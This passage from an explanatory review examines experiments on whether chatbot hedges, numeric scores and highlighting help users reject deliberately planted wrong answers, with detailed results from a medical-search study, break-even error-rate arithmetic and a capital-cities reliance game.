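# Expressed uncertainty in chatbot answers and whether users accept planted errors

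## How the experiments plant errors and measure acceptance

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to write from very large collections of text. Some of their replies are false but usually read as smoothly as true ones, so a reader who cannot check them may act on a mistake. Researchers have therefore called for chatbots to express uncertainty by attaching words, a number or a coloured mark to answers that may be wrong. Experiments are needed to test whether this works, which it does only if readers then reject more of the wrong answers without also rejecting the right ones.

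The experiments use planted errors, wrong chatbot answers that the experimenters knowingly show to participants. The basic design predates chatbots. Researchers studying human advice used a "judge-advisor" framework, in which one person, the judge, receives advice from another and decides what to do with it. They counted how often the judge took the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the measurement of reliance on AI back to that work.

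### The common design

A participant reads a hard factual question and a chatbot's answer to it. The researchers prepared the answer beforehand and know whether it is right. They randomly assign how sure it sounds. The participant may be allowed to search the web or open the chatbot's sources before submitting a final answer. If the final answer matches the chatbot's, the researchers count it as acceptance, which many papers call "agreement" or "reliance".

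In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) say they generated all answers in advance because participants in live conversations would each have read something different, which would have spoiled the comparison.

Researchers plant errors either by reusing a real system's mistakes or by inventing wrong answers. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an experiment on medical search, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) put questions to Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and kept eight answers, four correct and four wrong, along with the system's explanations and citations. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked for the capitals of little-known countries and invented wrong answers by naming the largest city that is not the capital, such as Luganville instead of Port Vila for Vanuatu. Invented errors are uniform, but real ones are probably closer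 to what users meet, since a wrong answer is harder to detect when it comes with a paragraph of plausible support than when it is only a city name.

Experiments can vary the chatbot's wording independently of correctness or tie the two together. Kim and colleagues randomly chose half of the answers to carry wording that expressed doubt, whether the answers were right or wrong. The doubt therefore didn't indicate which answers were wrong, but the researchers could measure the effect of the same words on both kinds. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) also separates confidence from correctness but varies more factors, combining correct and incorrect answers with high and low confidence, three topics and four ways of displaying the confidence. Zhou and colleagues instead tied the wording to correctness in several of their settings to see whether people learn over many rounds how well a chatbot's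 phrases indicate correctness.

### Hard questions, many errors and a group without the chatbot

A chatbot's wording has little influence on participants who already know the answer. Kim and colleagues therefore required questions that most lay people could not answer, whose answers popular search engines would not show directly, and that researchers could mark objectively. They built yes/no questions from a medical dataset and made some of them harder to look up. Zhou and colleagues used the capitals that players of an online trivia site found most difficult.

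In these experiments, about half the chatbot's answers are usually wrong, for two reasons. First, rarer errors would yield less data. If the chatbot erred once in twenty answers, most participants in an eight-question session would never see a planted error. Second, with an even split, participants gain nothing by responding the same way every time. In Kim and colleagues' question set, someone who always agrees with the chatbot scores 50%, as does someone who guesses or always answers "yes". Zhou and colleagues gave participants one point for relying on a right answer, deducted one for relying on a wrong answer, and gave none for choosing to look the answer up, so always relying and never relying both score zero.

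Planting errors makes the chatbot artificially inaccurate. Kim and colleagues list this low accuracy among their limitations, and it greatly affects what we can conclude from a rise in participants' scores, as the arithmetic below shows.

A match between two answers does not prove that one caused the other. This is why Kim and colleagues also recruited 114 people who answered the same eight questions with no chatbot at all. On the four questions that the chatbot got wrong, these people were right 64.7% of the time. The questions allow only "yes" or "no", so the other 35% or so gave the chatbot's wrong answer without having seen it. An acceptance rate of 35% for planted errors in that experiment is therefore what one would expect from a chatbot that influenced nobody. (The group was not working from memory. Its members could use the web, and they reported doing so for more than nine answers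 in ten.)

Villavicencio and colleagues did not include such a control group. Their comparisons between displays are still valid, because random assignment gives every group the same baseline error rate on average. But the researchers cannot tell how many of the accepted errors were due to the chatbot.

Another way to find the floor is to ask each participant for a first answer before showing the chatbot's. Most research on AI advice does this. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments it reviewed. The procedure allows a stricter definition of reliance, such as the one in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers only cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. Kim and colleagues skipped the first answer because they did not expect participants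 to have one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) objects more generally that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment before the AI's advice arrives, and that people may stick to a first answer once they have given it.

### Ways of sounding sure or unsure

A hedge is wording that signals doubt, and a strengthener is wording that signals certainty. An answer with neither is a plain statement. Zhou and colleagues call hedges "weakeners". A first-person hedge has the chatbot speak as "I", while an impersonal hedge has no speaker. Confidence can also appear as a number or as shading on particular words. Applied to the question of Mauritania's capital, the forms look roughly like this:

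| Form | Example | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | It's Nouakchott. | Zhou and colleagues |
| Strengthener | I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott. | Zhou and colleagues |
| First-person hedge | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | Zhou and colleagues |
| Impersonal hedge | It's not clear, but it seems like it's Nouakchott. | Kim and colleagues |
| Numeric score | It's Nouakchott. Uncertainty: 30% | Villavicencio and colleagues |
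| Highlighted words | It's Nouakchott, with red shading behind the city's name | Villavicencio and colleagues |

In the medical search experiment, the hedge replaced only the opening "Yes" or "No", so any difference in acceptance between the versions must come from those few words or from chance. The visual displays change more at once. Villavicencio and colleagues showed the single score as a bar, the word scores as darker or lighter red, and, in a third version, the answer's reasoning as a diagram with a score on each step. Participants may react to the diagram's layout as much as to its numbers.

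### Overreliance, underreliance, calibration, discrimination

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view and found it in ten of their 22 studies. Another ten used measures that depend on the participant's first answer. For these measures, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance as switching from a correct first answer to the AI's wrong one. Percentages from the two schemes are not directly comparable, because the traditional count includes people whose first answer was already wrong.

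These experiments measure reliance, not trust. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude towards the whole system and develops over time. For example, someone short of time may accept an answer from a chatbot they do not trust.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. When a chatbot is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. A chatbot that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. If it instead gave every right answer 60% and every wrong one 50%, it would be badly calibrated, but a user who noticed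 the pattern could catch every error.

Both terms apply to the reader's confidence as well as the chatbot's. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants' confidence in a model's answers matched the answers' accuracy much less closely than the model's own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated the models' accuracy.

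### Selective caution and general distrust

If half the answers are wrong and a hedge lowers overall acceptance from 80% to 72%, acceptance of wrong answers may have dropped by 12 points and acceptance of correct ones by 4. Readers have then become selectively cautious, and the share of their answers that are correct rises by 4 points. But acceptance of both may instead have dropped by 8 points, in which case readers simply believe the chatbot less and their accuracy doesn't change.

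Schoeffer and colleagues give a starker example. An AI gives ten yes/no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven. The acceptance rate is 70% whichever seven the person accepts, but the person's final decisions are 100% correct if those are the seven right ones and 40% correct if they include all three wrong ones.

Final accuracy alone is similarly ambiguous. In another of their examples, again with an AI that is right 70% of the time, one change to the display lowers acceptance from 50% to 30% and another raises it from 50% to 90%, yet both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. An experiment on hedging therefore has to report acceptance separately for right and wrong answers.

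Guo and colleagues measure the two kinds of failure on one scale. They first calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's and always picks the one with the higher expected score. They then require this decision-maker to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real participants did, but still in the cases where accepting helps most. The resulting drop in score is the loss from accepting too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between this restricted score and the participants' actual score is the loss from accepting on the wrong occasions. The method needs participants' own first answers, so it doesn't directly apply to chatbot experiments that don't collect them.

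A randomly placed hedge contains no information about which answers are wrong, but it can still produce selective caution because readers supply that information themselves. The hedge may prompt them to search the web or to take seriously a suspicion they would otherwise have dropped, and either will lead them to reject more wrong answers than right ones.

### The break-even error rate

Selective caution can still leave users worse off, because a chatbot usually gives many more right answers than wrong ones. Take yes/no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer automatically yields the right one. Let a hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers by G percentage points and acceptance of correct answers by L points, and let e be the share of wrong answers among the hedged ones. Out of 100 hedged answers, the hedge then prevents e × G errors and causes (1 − e) × L new ones. Users gain when

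e × G > (1 − e) × L, which is the same as e > L / (L + G).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Hedging raises users' accuracy only if more than that share of the hedged answers are wrong.

An invented example shows how much the placement of hedges matters. Suppose L is 4 and G is 12, so a hedge works three times as strongly on errors as on correct answers. The break-even rate is then 4/16, or 25%. Suppose also that a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong.

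| Answers hedged | Wrong among them | Errors prevented | Errors caused | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 (10%) | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 more errors |
| 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 fewer errors |

Both rows have the same words and readers but differ in the chatbot's discrimination, which is its ability to put the hedge mostly on wrong answers.

When a hedge causes only general distrust, L equals G and the break-even rate is 50%. This agrees with what Schoeffer and colleagues prove about people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones. If the AI is right more than half the time, these people's expected accuracy falls with every recommendation they reject. If it is right 90% of the time, each 10-point drop in acceptance lowers their expected accuracy by 8 points.

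When exactly half the answers in an experiment are wrong, doubting right and wrong answers equally leaves participants' scores unchanged, so any hedge with G larger than L will raise them, however slightly. For a chatbot that hedges everything and errs 10% of the time, G would have to be more than nine times L to raise scores, and at a 5% error rate more than nineteen times. The rise in accuracy that an experiment reports therefore does not transfer to a chatbot that errs less often. The separate changes in acceptance transfer more readily, but they may also shift, because people rely more on an AI that seems better and may soon stop noticing a hedge that appears on every answer.

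The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong answer does three times the harm of rejecting a correct one, as it might with questions about drug doses, the break-even rate becomes L / (L + 3G). In the invented example that is 10%, and the benefit and harm of hedging all 100 answers would be equal.

With more than two options, a reader who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one. If there are four options, a reader who guesses among the remaining three will be right a third of the time. The benefit therefore shrinks to G/3, the break-even rate in the example doubles to 50%, and the selective hedging in the table's second row now does more harm than good. The result also depends on what else a doubtful reader can do. Zhou and colleagues' participants could look the capital up, which neither gained nor lost them points. Under that scoring, the original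 threshold of L / (L + G) applies again, in points instead of correct answers.

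## First-person and impersonal hedges on medical search answers

The medical search experiment by Kim and colleagues provides the inputs to the break-even formula for two kinds of hedge. The researchers preregistered it, meaning that before collecting data they filed their hypotheses, planned analyses and rules for discarding data.

### The four groups and the wording

In September 2023 the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They collected 656 complete responses, discarded 252 (38.4%) under the preregistered rules, and kept 404. They had randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Of the 404 participants, 104 saw only plain answers, 92 saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, 94 saw impersonal hedges on half, and 114 worked without the chatbot. The eight questions included whether fever is a common symptom of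 jock itch and whether an adult who has never had chickenpox can get shingles.

The first-person hedges began "I'm not sure, but" or "I'm not certain, but" and continued with a phrase such as "it seems to me", "it seems like" or "I would guess". The impersonal hedges began "It's unclear", "It's not clear" or "There is uncertainty" and always continued "but it seems like". The researchers compared the two because marketing research had found that people are more persuasive when they hedge in the first person ("I feel like") than impersonally ("It feels like"). If first-person wording makes messages more persuasive in general, it should also make a warning about uncertainty more persuasive.

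Everyone who saw the chatbot first read a notice that its answers might be wrong even when they sounded convincing, much like the general disclaimers on commercial chatbots. Because the plain-answer group read this notice too, the experiment measures the added effect of expressing doubt about particular answers.

### Acceptance and accuracy

| Percentage of answers | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No chatbot |
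|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer same as the chatbot's | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 58.4 |
| Final answer correct | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Correct, where the chatbot was right | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct, where the chatbot was wrong | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 64.7 |

These are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between participants and between questions. Each row comes from a separate model, so the last two rows do not average exactly to the second row.

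People who read the chatbot's answers without hedges agreed with them 80.9% of the time. People who never saw the chatbot gave the same answers 58.4% of the time, so reading its answers raised agreement by about 22 points. First-person hedges lowered agreement to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal hedges changed both figures in the same direction, but not by statistically significant amounts.

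First-person hedges did better than plain answers. The estimates suggest that they also do better than impersonal hedges, but a direct comparison of the two hedged groups found no significant difference in acceptance or accuracy. Inattention is an unlikely reason for the weaker result with impersonal hedges, since 88.3% of that group said they had noticed the hedges, against 90.2% of the first-person group.

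### Errors caught and correct answers kept

The last two rows of the table come from an exploratory analysis that was not preregistered. Participants who saw hedged answers were selectively cautious. Their accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong was 47.8% with first-person hedges and 40.1% with impersonal hedges, compared with 33.0% with plain answers, and neither group did worse than the plain-answer group on the questions the chatbot got right.

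Participants accepted 67.0% of the planted errors when the chatbot stated them plainly, 59.9% when it used impersonal hedges and 52.2% when it used first-person hedges. The no-chatbot group got 35.3% of these questions wrong, so the plain chatbot added about 32 percentage points of error. First-person hedges removed nearly half of that increase and impersonal hedges less than a quarter. Even with first-person hedges, participants did much worse on these questions than those who had no chatbot.

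Overall, too, the no-chatbot group was the most accurate. That result depends heavily on the chatbot being wrong half the time. Plain answers raised accuracy by 10.6 points where the chatbot was right and lowered it by 31.7 points where it was wrong. If readers reacted the same way to a more accurate chatbot, they would be more accurate with it than without it if fewer than about 25% of its answers were wrong. With first-person hedges, the limit would be about 42%.

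The hedges fell on right and wrong answers alike, so readers must have told the errors apart by other means. Three of the four wrong answers contained clues:

- Asked whether Benadryl contains more antihistamine than Rhinocort, the chatbot answered no, then explained that Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort a steroid.
- Asked whether the US drug regulator has approved spironolactone for acne, it answered yes, but added that the drug is mainly for heart failure and high blood pressure and that doctors "sometimes prescribe it for acne as well".
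- Asked whether deep vein thrombosis is a common side effect of Ocella, a contraceptive pill, it answered yes and then called the condition a serious side effect, which is a different matter.

In the Ocella example, the hedge may have worked partly because it replaced the word "Yes", and without that word the sentence no longer answers the question about how common the condition is. The fourth error reversed the order in which the drug dupilumab was approved for two conditions, and readers had only the dates and the links to help them spot it. Hedges would probably help less against such errors, because a reader who becomes suspicious finds nothing wrong in the text and has to look elsewhere.

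### Suspicion of the answers without a hedge

In both hedged groups, half of the answers had no hedge and matched the plain-answer group's answers word for word, so Kim and colleagues could compare hedged with unhedged answers within each group. The next table gives their results as acceptance rates.

| Group | Answers | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
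| Plain answers | All | 88.5 | 67.0 |
| First-person hedges | Without a hedge | 92.9 | 56.4 |
| First-person hedges | With a hedge | 89.2 | 48.0 |
| Impersonal hedges | Without a hedge | 94.8 | 67.2 |
| Impersonal hedges | With a hedge | 83.1 | 52.0 |

Impersonal hedges mainly affected acceptance of the answers that contained them. Overall, participants in the impersonal-hedge group accepted 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant difference. They accepted unhedged wrong answers as often as the plain-answer group did.

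In the first-person group, the corresponding drop, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was smaller and not significant. But these participants rejected 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% in the plain-answer group. First-person hedges seem to have made people suspicious of the chatbot as a whole. This would explain why the first-person hedge looks stronger in comparisons between groups and weaker in comparisons between hedged and unhedged answers within a group, because suspicion of the unhedged answers narrows the difference within the group.

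The first-person group accepted 92.9% of the correct unhedged answers and the plain-answer group 88.5%, whereas general disbelief would have lowered acceptance of correct answers too. Participants in the first-person group may have examined more of the answers and accepted the correct ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The 43.6% figure is based on about 184 answers and the 33.0% figure on about 416, so the 10.6-point difference between them has a margin of error of at least 8 points. The researchers did not test that difference.

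Participants' explanations of the hedges fit the idea that doubt spreads from one answer to others. The exit questionnaire asked when and why the chatbot expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people in the hedged groups, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the particular question, for instance because it found conflicting sources or none. Ten thought the question was hard, and five took the hedge as advice to check. A few suspected other motives, such as a wish to seem thoughtful or, in one person's words, "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Someone who thinks a hedge is there to avoid liability has little reason to check that answer more closely than others.

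Participants explained the two wordings somewhat differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the chatbot's limits, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting or unreliable information or the difficulty of the question (51.5% against 41.3%). A reader who doubts the chatbot may reasonably doubt what it says next, whereas "It's not clear" concerns only the current question. This mechanism is plausible, but only 19 people in the first-person group and 7 in the impersonal group blamed the chatbot's limits.

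The word "I" probably doesn't produce the effect by itself. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) describes an experiment in which 2,165 people received answers without hedges that opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Overall, the pronoun made no difference to how trustworthy or human the system seemed. On questions about medications, the topic closest to the medical search experiment, "I" made the answers seem more accurate and less risky. If that carried over, the pronoun alone would have raised acceptance, so the lower acceptance in the first-person group must be at least partly due to the doubt expressed with it. Kim and colleagues likewise found that first-person hedges did not make the chatbot seem more human.

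### Break-even rates from the data

The numbers below show how much acceptance of correct answers (L) and wrong answers (G) dropped with hedging within each group, and the resulting break-even rates.

| Hedge | L (points) | G (points) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 3.7 | 8.4 | about 31% |
| Impersonal | 11.7 | 15.2 | about 43% |

The paper reports acceptance of correct unhedged answers as 92.9% in its figure but 92.2% in its text, and the first-person result depends on which value is used. With the lower value, L is 3.0 points and the break-even rate is about 26%.

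By these estimates, a first-person hedge helps users only if at least about three in ten of the hedged answers are wrong. For an impersonal hedge, the share must be more than four in ten. If a chatbot were wrong 10% of the time and put a first-person hedge on every answer, the hedge would prevent 0.8 user errors per 100 answers and cause 3.3. An impersonal hedge would prevent 1.5 and cause 10.5.

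Half of the hedged answers in the experiment were wrong, which is above both thresholds but not far above the impersonal one. Accordingly, participants in both groups were only slightly, and not significantly, more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones: 75.7% versus 73.6% in the first-person group, and 70.3% versus 69.4% in the impersonal group.

These losses on correct answers are consistent with the earlier finding that neither hedged group lost anything, because the two comparisons use the same data but different baselines. The earlier finding compares each hedged group with the plain-answer group, while the losses compare hedged with unhedged answers within a group. Participants accepted unhedged correct answers more often in the first-person group (92.9%) and the impersonal group (94.8%) than the plain-answer group accepted the same text (88.5%). An answer without a hedge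 may look surer when other answers have one. In the impersonal group, acceptance of correct answers fell to 83.1% with a hedge and rose to 94.8% without one, and these changes roughly cancel out in the group's average of 88.7%. In the first-person group, acceptance of hedged correct answers was 89.2%, no lower than in the plain-answer group, so all of the apparent loss comes from the higher baseline.

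The comparison between groups is more relevant to a company deciding whether its chatbot should hedge at all, because it includes the effect on every answer. The comparison within groups fits better if the chatbot already hedges some answers and the company is considering whether to hedge one more. A chatbot that hedged everything would also lose the benefit to unhedged answers, since it would have no plain answers to look better by contrast.

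The data are too imprecise to show that hedging would help however rarely the chatbot erred. The comparison between groups implies this if taken literally, because L is slightly negative and there is therefore no break-even rate. But the difference of 1.7 points on correct answers between the first-person and plain-answer groups has a margin of error of about 4 points, even if every answer is treated as independent, which overstates the precision. A true loss of 2.6 points would be compatible with that result and would put the break-even rate at about 15%. Many chatbots in ordinary use will be wrong less often than that on everyday questions, and for them the experiment doesn't show whether hedging half of all answers at random would help or harm.

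The within-group rates are even less precise. For first-person hedges, the margins of error are about 6 points on L and 10 on G, so either drop could be zero. For impersonal hedges, both drops are clearly above zero, but their ratio is uncertain. The difference between 31% and 43% may well be due to chance.

The first-person hedges were also worded unevenly, with "I would guess" or "I'd guess" appearing in those for three of the four correct answers and none of the wrong ones. If "guess" sounds weaker than "seems", this lowered acceptance of correct answers in particular and made the first-person break-even rate too high. The second half of the impersonal hedges was the same on all eight answers, so it had no such imbalance.

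### Searching, clicking and time

If hedges lead people to check a chatbot's answers, people who see them should search more before answering. The clearest change in searching, however, came from having the chatbot at all. Participants without it reported basing 92.9% of their answers on their own internet searches, compared with 19.1% for those given plain answers. The figure was 27.0% in the first-person group and 23.2% in the impersonal group, and neither differed significantly from the plain-answer group. At best, hedging restored a small part of the searching that the chatbot had replaced.

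Comparisons within the hedged groups show firmer signs of an effect. First-person hedges raised the share of answers for which participants reported searching, from 23.0% when the answer was unhedged to 34.1% when it was hedged. Both kinds of hedge made participants less likely to name the chatbot's answer as a basis for their own, with the share falling from 73.2% to 57.4% in the first-person group and from 79.7% to 62.9% in the impersonal group. Thirteen people wrote that the chatbot's expressed uncertainty had led them to search, and eleven that it had led them to the links in the answer.

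The recorded clicks do not support the second claim. In the impersonal group, participants opened at least one link on 32.4% of unhedged answers and 33.0% of hedged ones, and the first-person group showed no significant change either. Clicking depended largely on personal habit. Of the 94 people in the impersonal group, 50 never opened a link and 17 opened at least one on every question. Only the other 27 opened links on some questions but not others.

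People also reported reading the sources far more often than they opened them. In the raw data, participants in the three chatbot groups clicked a source link for 30.6% to 34.9% of answers but named the linked sources as a basis for 64.2% to 71.6%. Some of this gap may come from faulty self-report, and some participants may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One wrote that if a link's title agreed with the answer, they "assumed it was the right answer". A title that repeats the chatbot's error would reassure such a reader.

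The setting may also reduce how often people click on sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants clicked on sources at a rate of 63.8% in the first of two studies and 25.8% in the second, an online experiment. A hedge might lead to more checking among people who have a personal reason to get the answer right.

Participants in the impersonal group took longer on hedged answers than on unhedged ones, averaging 2.23 minutes versus 1.84, a significant difference of about 23 seconds. The first-person group averaged 2.19 and 2.00 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. Total time hardly differed among the three chatbot groups, which all averaged more than two minutes per question, compared with 1.57 minutes for people without the chatbot. In this experiment, people using the plain chatbot were both slower and less accurate than people without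 it.

### Confidence and trust

After each question, participants rated their confidence in the chatbot's answer on a five-point scale. Average confidence was significantly lower in the first-person group (3.66) than in the plain-answer group (3.95). The impersonal group's average of 3.80 did not differ significantly from either.

Participants' confidence in their final answers was about the same in all four groups, between 4.22 and 4.34. The plain-answer group, which was right about a third of the time when the chatbot was wrong, felt as sure overall as the more accurate groups. Within the hedged groups, however, a hedge from the chatbot made people slightly less sure of their final answer to that question.

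The exit questionnaire measured trust beliefs and trust intentions. Six statements covered trust beliefs, which are opinions about the system's competence, honesty and good intentions. Four covered trust intentions, or willingness to depend on the system. Participants again rated each statement out of five, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

| Measure | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
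|---|---|---|---|
| Trust beliefs | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Trust intentions | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges significantly lowered trust intentions compared with both plain answers and impersonal hedges. This was the only outcome on which the two kinds of hedge differed significantly. Trust beliefs did not change. One participant in the first-person group complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers".

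Ratings of the individual statements suggest why beliefs held steady while intentions fell. Agreement that the system is competent and effective was lower in the first-person group than with plain answers (3.83 against 4.06), but the rating for truthfulness was higher (3.60 against 3.45). If these small differences are real (the researchers did not test them separately), people found the hedging chatbot less able but a little more truthful, and the two differences partly offset each other in the average. The largest fall in trust intentions was on the statement "I can always rely on AI system A to find information", from 3.46 to 2.97. The first-person group had just seen the system express doubt in four of eight answers, which probably made them less willing to agree with "always".

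Reluctance to rely on a source that is wrong half the time is also sensible. Lower trust intention would be a problem if the chatbot were accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn about it in settings where people already trust a system too little. Impersonal hedges avoided this problem in the experiment, but participants who saw them also accepted more of the planted errors.

Participants gave no sign of finding the chatbot more transparent when it hedged, although the researchers had thought they might. On the statement that they understood when its answers might be wrong, both hedged groups averaged 3.68 and the plain-answer group averaged 3.80. The hedges were random, so the hedged groups had no reason to feel better informed.

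### Eight questions and a crowd of online workers

The evidence for first-person hedges over plain answers is fairly good within this experiment, because the findings on overall acceptance and accuracy were preregistered. However, the researchers examined thirteen outcomes, and with that many tests, one or two will often pass the usual significance threshold by chance. The gain in accuracy also passed a stricter threshold, while the falls in acceptance and in trust intentions passed only the usual one.

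All the evidence on planted errors comes from four wrong answers. The statistical models allow some questions to be harder than others but assume that a hedge has the same effect on each. If the hedge worked mainly on the Benadryl and Ocella answers, where the text revealed the error, the average would not show this, and four other errors might have produced a different result.

The participants are another reason for caution. The researchers first admitted only workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which rewards good past performance, and discarded 5 of 101 responses. After a week they had too few people, so they dropped the requirement and then discarded 247 of 555 responses. The most common reason was failing a memory check, which asked participants to pick out the questions they had just answered. Others gave the same answer to every question or wrote text that was off-topic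 or identical to someone else's. About three quarters of the final sample came from this second round. The screening was strict, and the researchers ignored group membership when they judged the written answers, but it selected for attentive people, who may be more likely than most to notice a hedge and act on it.

Acceptance also varies across samples and sets of answers. When Villavicencio and colleagues reused the design in 2026 with participants from another recruitment site, those who saw no uncertainty display accepted 51.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 67.0% in the original experiment. A hedge has less overreliance to reduce when people accept fewer wrong answers without one.

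The participants received $5 for about twenty minutes of work on questions they had not chosen. People who search for their own symptoms have more at stake, and they can ask the chatbot to explain its answers, which these participants could not do. Kim and colleagues advise companies to test their wording on their own users before release, and regulators to avoid blanket requirements to express uncertainty until there is more research.

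The random hedges also differed from those of a well-designed system. A chatbot that hedged mostly when it was wrong might keep more of its users' goodwill. Participants in this experiment could not judge how well the hedges matched the chatbot's errors, because they answered only eight questions and were not told along the way which of the chatbot's answers were right.

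## Repeated rounds with calibrated and overconfident assistants

Zhou and colleagues built a game in which people can learn from experience whether to heed a chatbot's expressions of doubt. An assistant named Marvin answers questions about obscure capital cities, such as that of Palau, and in each round the participant either relies on Marvin or decides to look the answer up later. The researchers ran four versions of the game between September and November 2023, each with a different group of 25 people living in the United States. The first version measured how people interpreted Marvin's wording before they had any experience of it. In the other three, participants received feedback after every decision.

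### Opening words without an answer

In this first version, each participant saw only the beginning of Marvin's reply to each of 106 questions, such as "I think it's…". The replies never named a city, so there was no planted error to accept, and the results measure only how much people would rely on a reply that began in a given way. The researchers took the phrases from replies that nine publicly available language models gave when asked to state their certainty.

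| Opening words | Participants relied on Marvin (%) |
|---|---|
| Strengthener | 89.4 |
| Plain statement | 86.3 |
| Hedge | 9.5 |

Rates for single phrases ranged from 100% for "I know it's" to 0% for "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Milder wording fell in between, with 16% for "Maybe it's", 44% for "I think it's" and 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's". Each phrase had only about 25 judgments, so one judgment changes a rate by about 4 points and small gaps between phrases mean little.

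Plain statements such as "The answer is" came within about 3 points of strengtheners such as "I'm certain". Readers have to infer a model's uncertainty from its wording, and these participants inferred nearly as much confidence from plain statements as from strengtheners. Readers will therefore probably take a plainly stated wrong answer as confident, even if the model had little basis for it, and removing strengtheners from a chatbot's replies would hardly help. Zhou and colleagues recommend instead that models hedge without being asked and keep plain statements for answers they are likely to get right, which the models they examined rarely did.

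Experiments that show people actual wrong answers had similar results, though with lower figures. In the medical search experiment, participants accepted 67.0% of plainly stated errors, but they could read an explanation and search the web. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used mistakes that an AI had made in a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and the AI picked one and placed it where the person could not see it. The AI rarely expressed doubt and often just repeated the person's description. When 210 people judged recorded turns, those who saw only the AI's original message accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones.

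Poelitz and colleagues then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the wrong placements. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while acceptance of right ones was still 74%. Part of that improvement came from the descriptions, and the researchers could hedge only the wrong placements because they knew which ones were wrong. In another condition, they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely differed between right and wrong placements. People deferred to those hedges too, but their decisions did not improve.

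The Marvin game probably exaggerates the effect of hedges, because participants could look up an answer with one click and no searching. In the medical search experiment, where checking took effort, participants still accepted most of the hedged answers.

### Confidence that people attribute to algorithms

A plain statement sounds confident partly because people who state a fact flatly usually believe it. Expectations about machines may add to this. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on these expectations. In the first, 113 participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed. The agent gave no explanation or score. The researchers presented it as another person in some blocks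 and as a robot in others, but generated its accuracy and response times in the same way for both. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54.2 and the person's at 45.7.

The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm" (56.8 against 48.0). It was smaller in the experiment most like the Marvin game, where the agent chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population (63.2 against 59.1). There was no overall difference when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

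Colombatto and Fleming found that expecting a machine to be accurate makes people see more confidence in it. They first showed participants one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. Both algorithms then performed equally well, but participants rated the one with the better record as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). This expectation may also affect behaviour. In a further experiment, participants made a choice about the images, saw advice that sometimes disagreed with it, and could change their minds. They did so more often when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm than when it came from a person.

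Participants also judged faster responses to be more confident, so a chatbot that answers a hard question as quickly as an easy one could seem sure of both.

None of these agents was a chatbot, and none used words. The 4-point difference on the population questions is also much smaller than the gap of about 77 points between Marvin's plain and hedged openings, although the two scales measure different things. Most of the confidence people read into a plain chatbot answer probably comes from the plain wording, and a human adviser who spoke the same way might get a similar response, but the Marvin experiments had no human adviser for comparison.

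In the image experiments, the gap between machine and person narrowed but did not close as participants watched more choices, so experience corrected some of their initial impression. In the remaining versions of the Marvin game, the researchers examined the effect of experience when the assistant's own wording was misleading.

### Fifty rounds with feedback

Each of these versions lasted 50 rounds. Participants now saw Marvin's complete answer, with a strengthener or a hedge, and the game updated their score after each decision. They gained or lost a point for relying on Marvin, and their score stayed the same if they looked the answer up.

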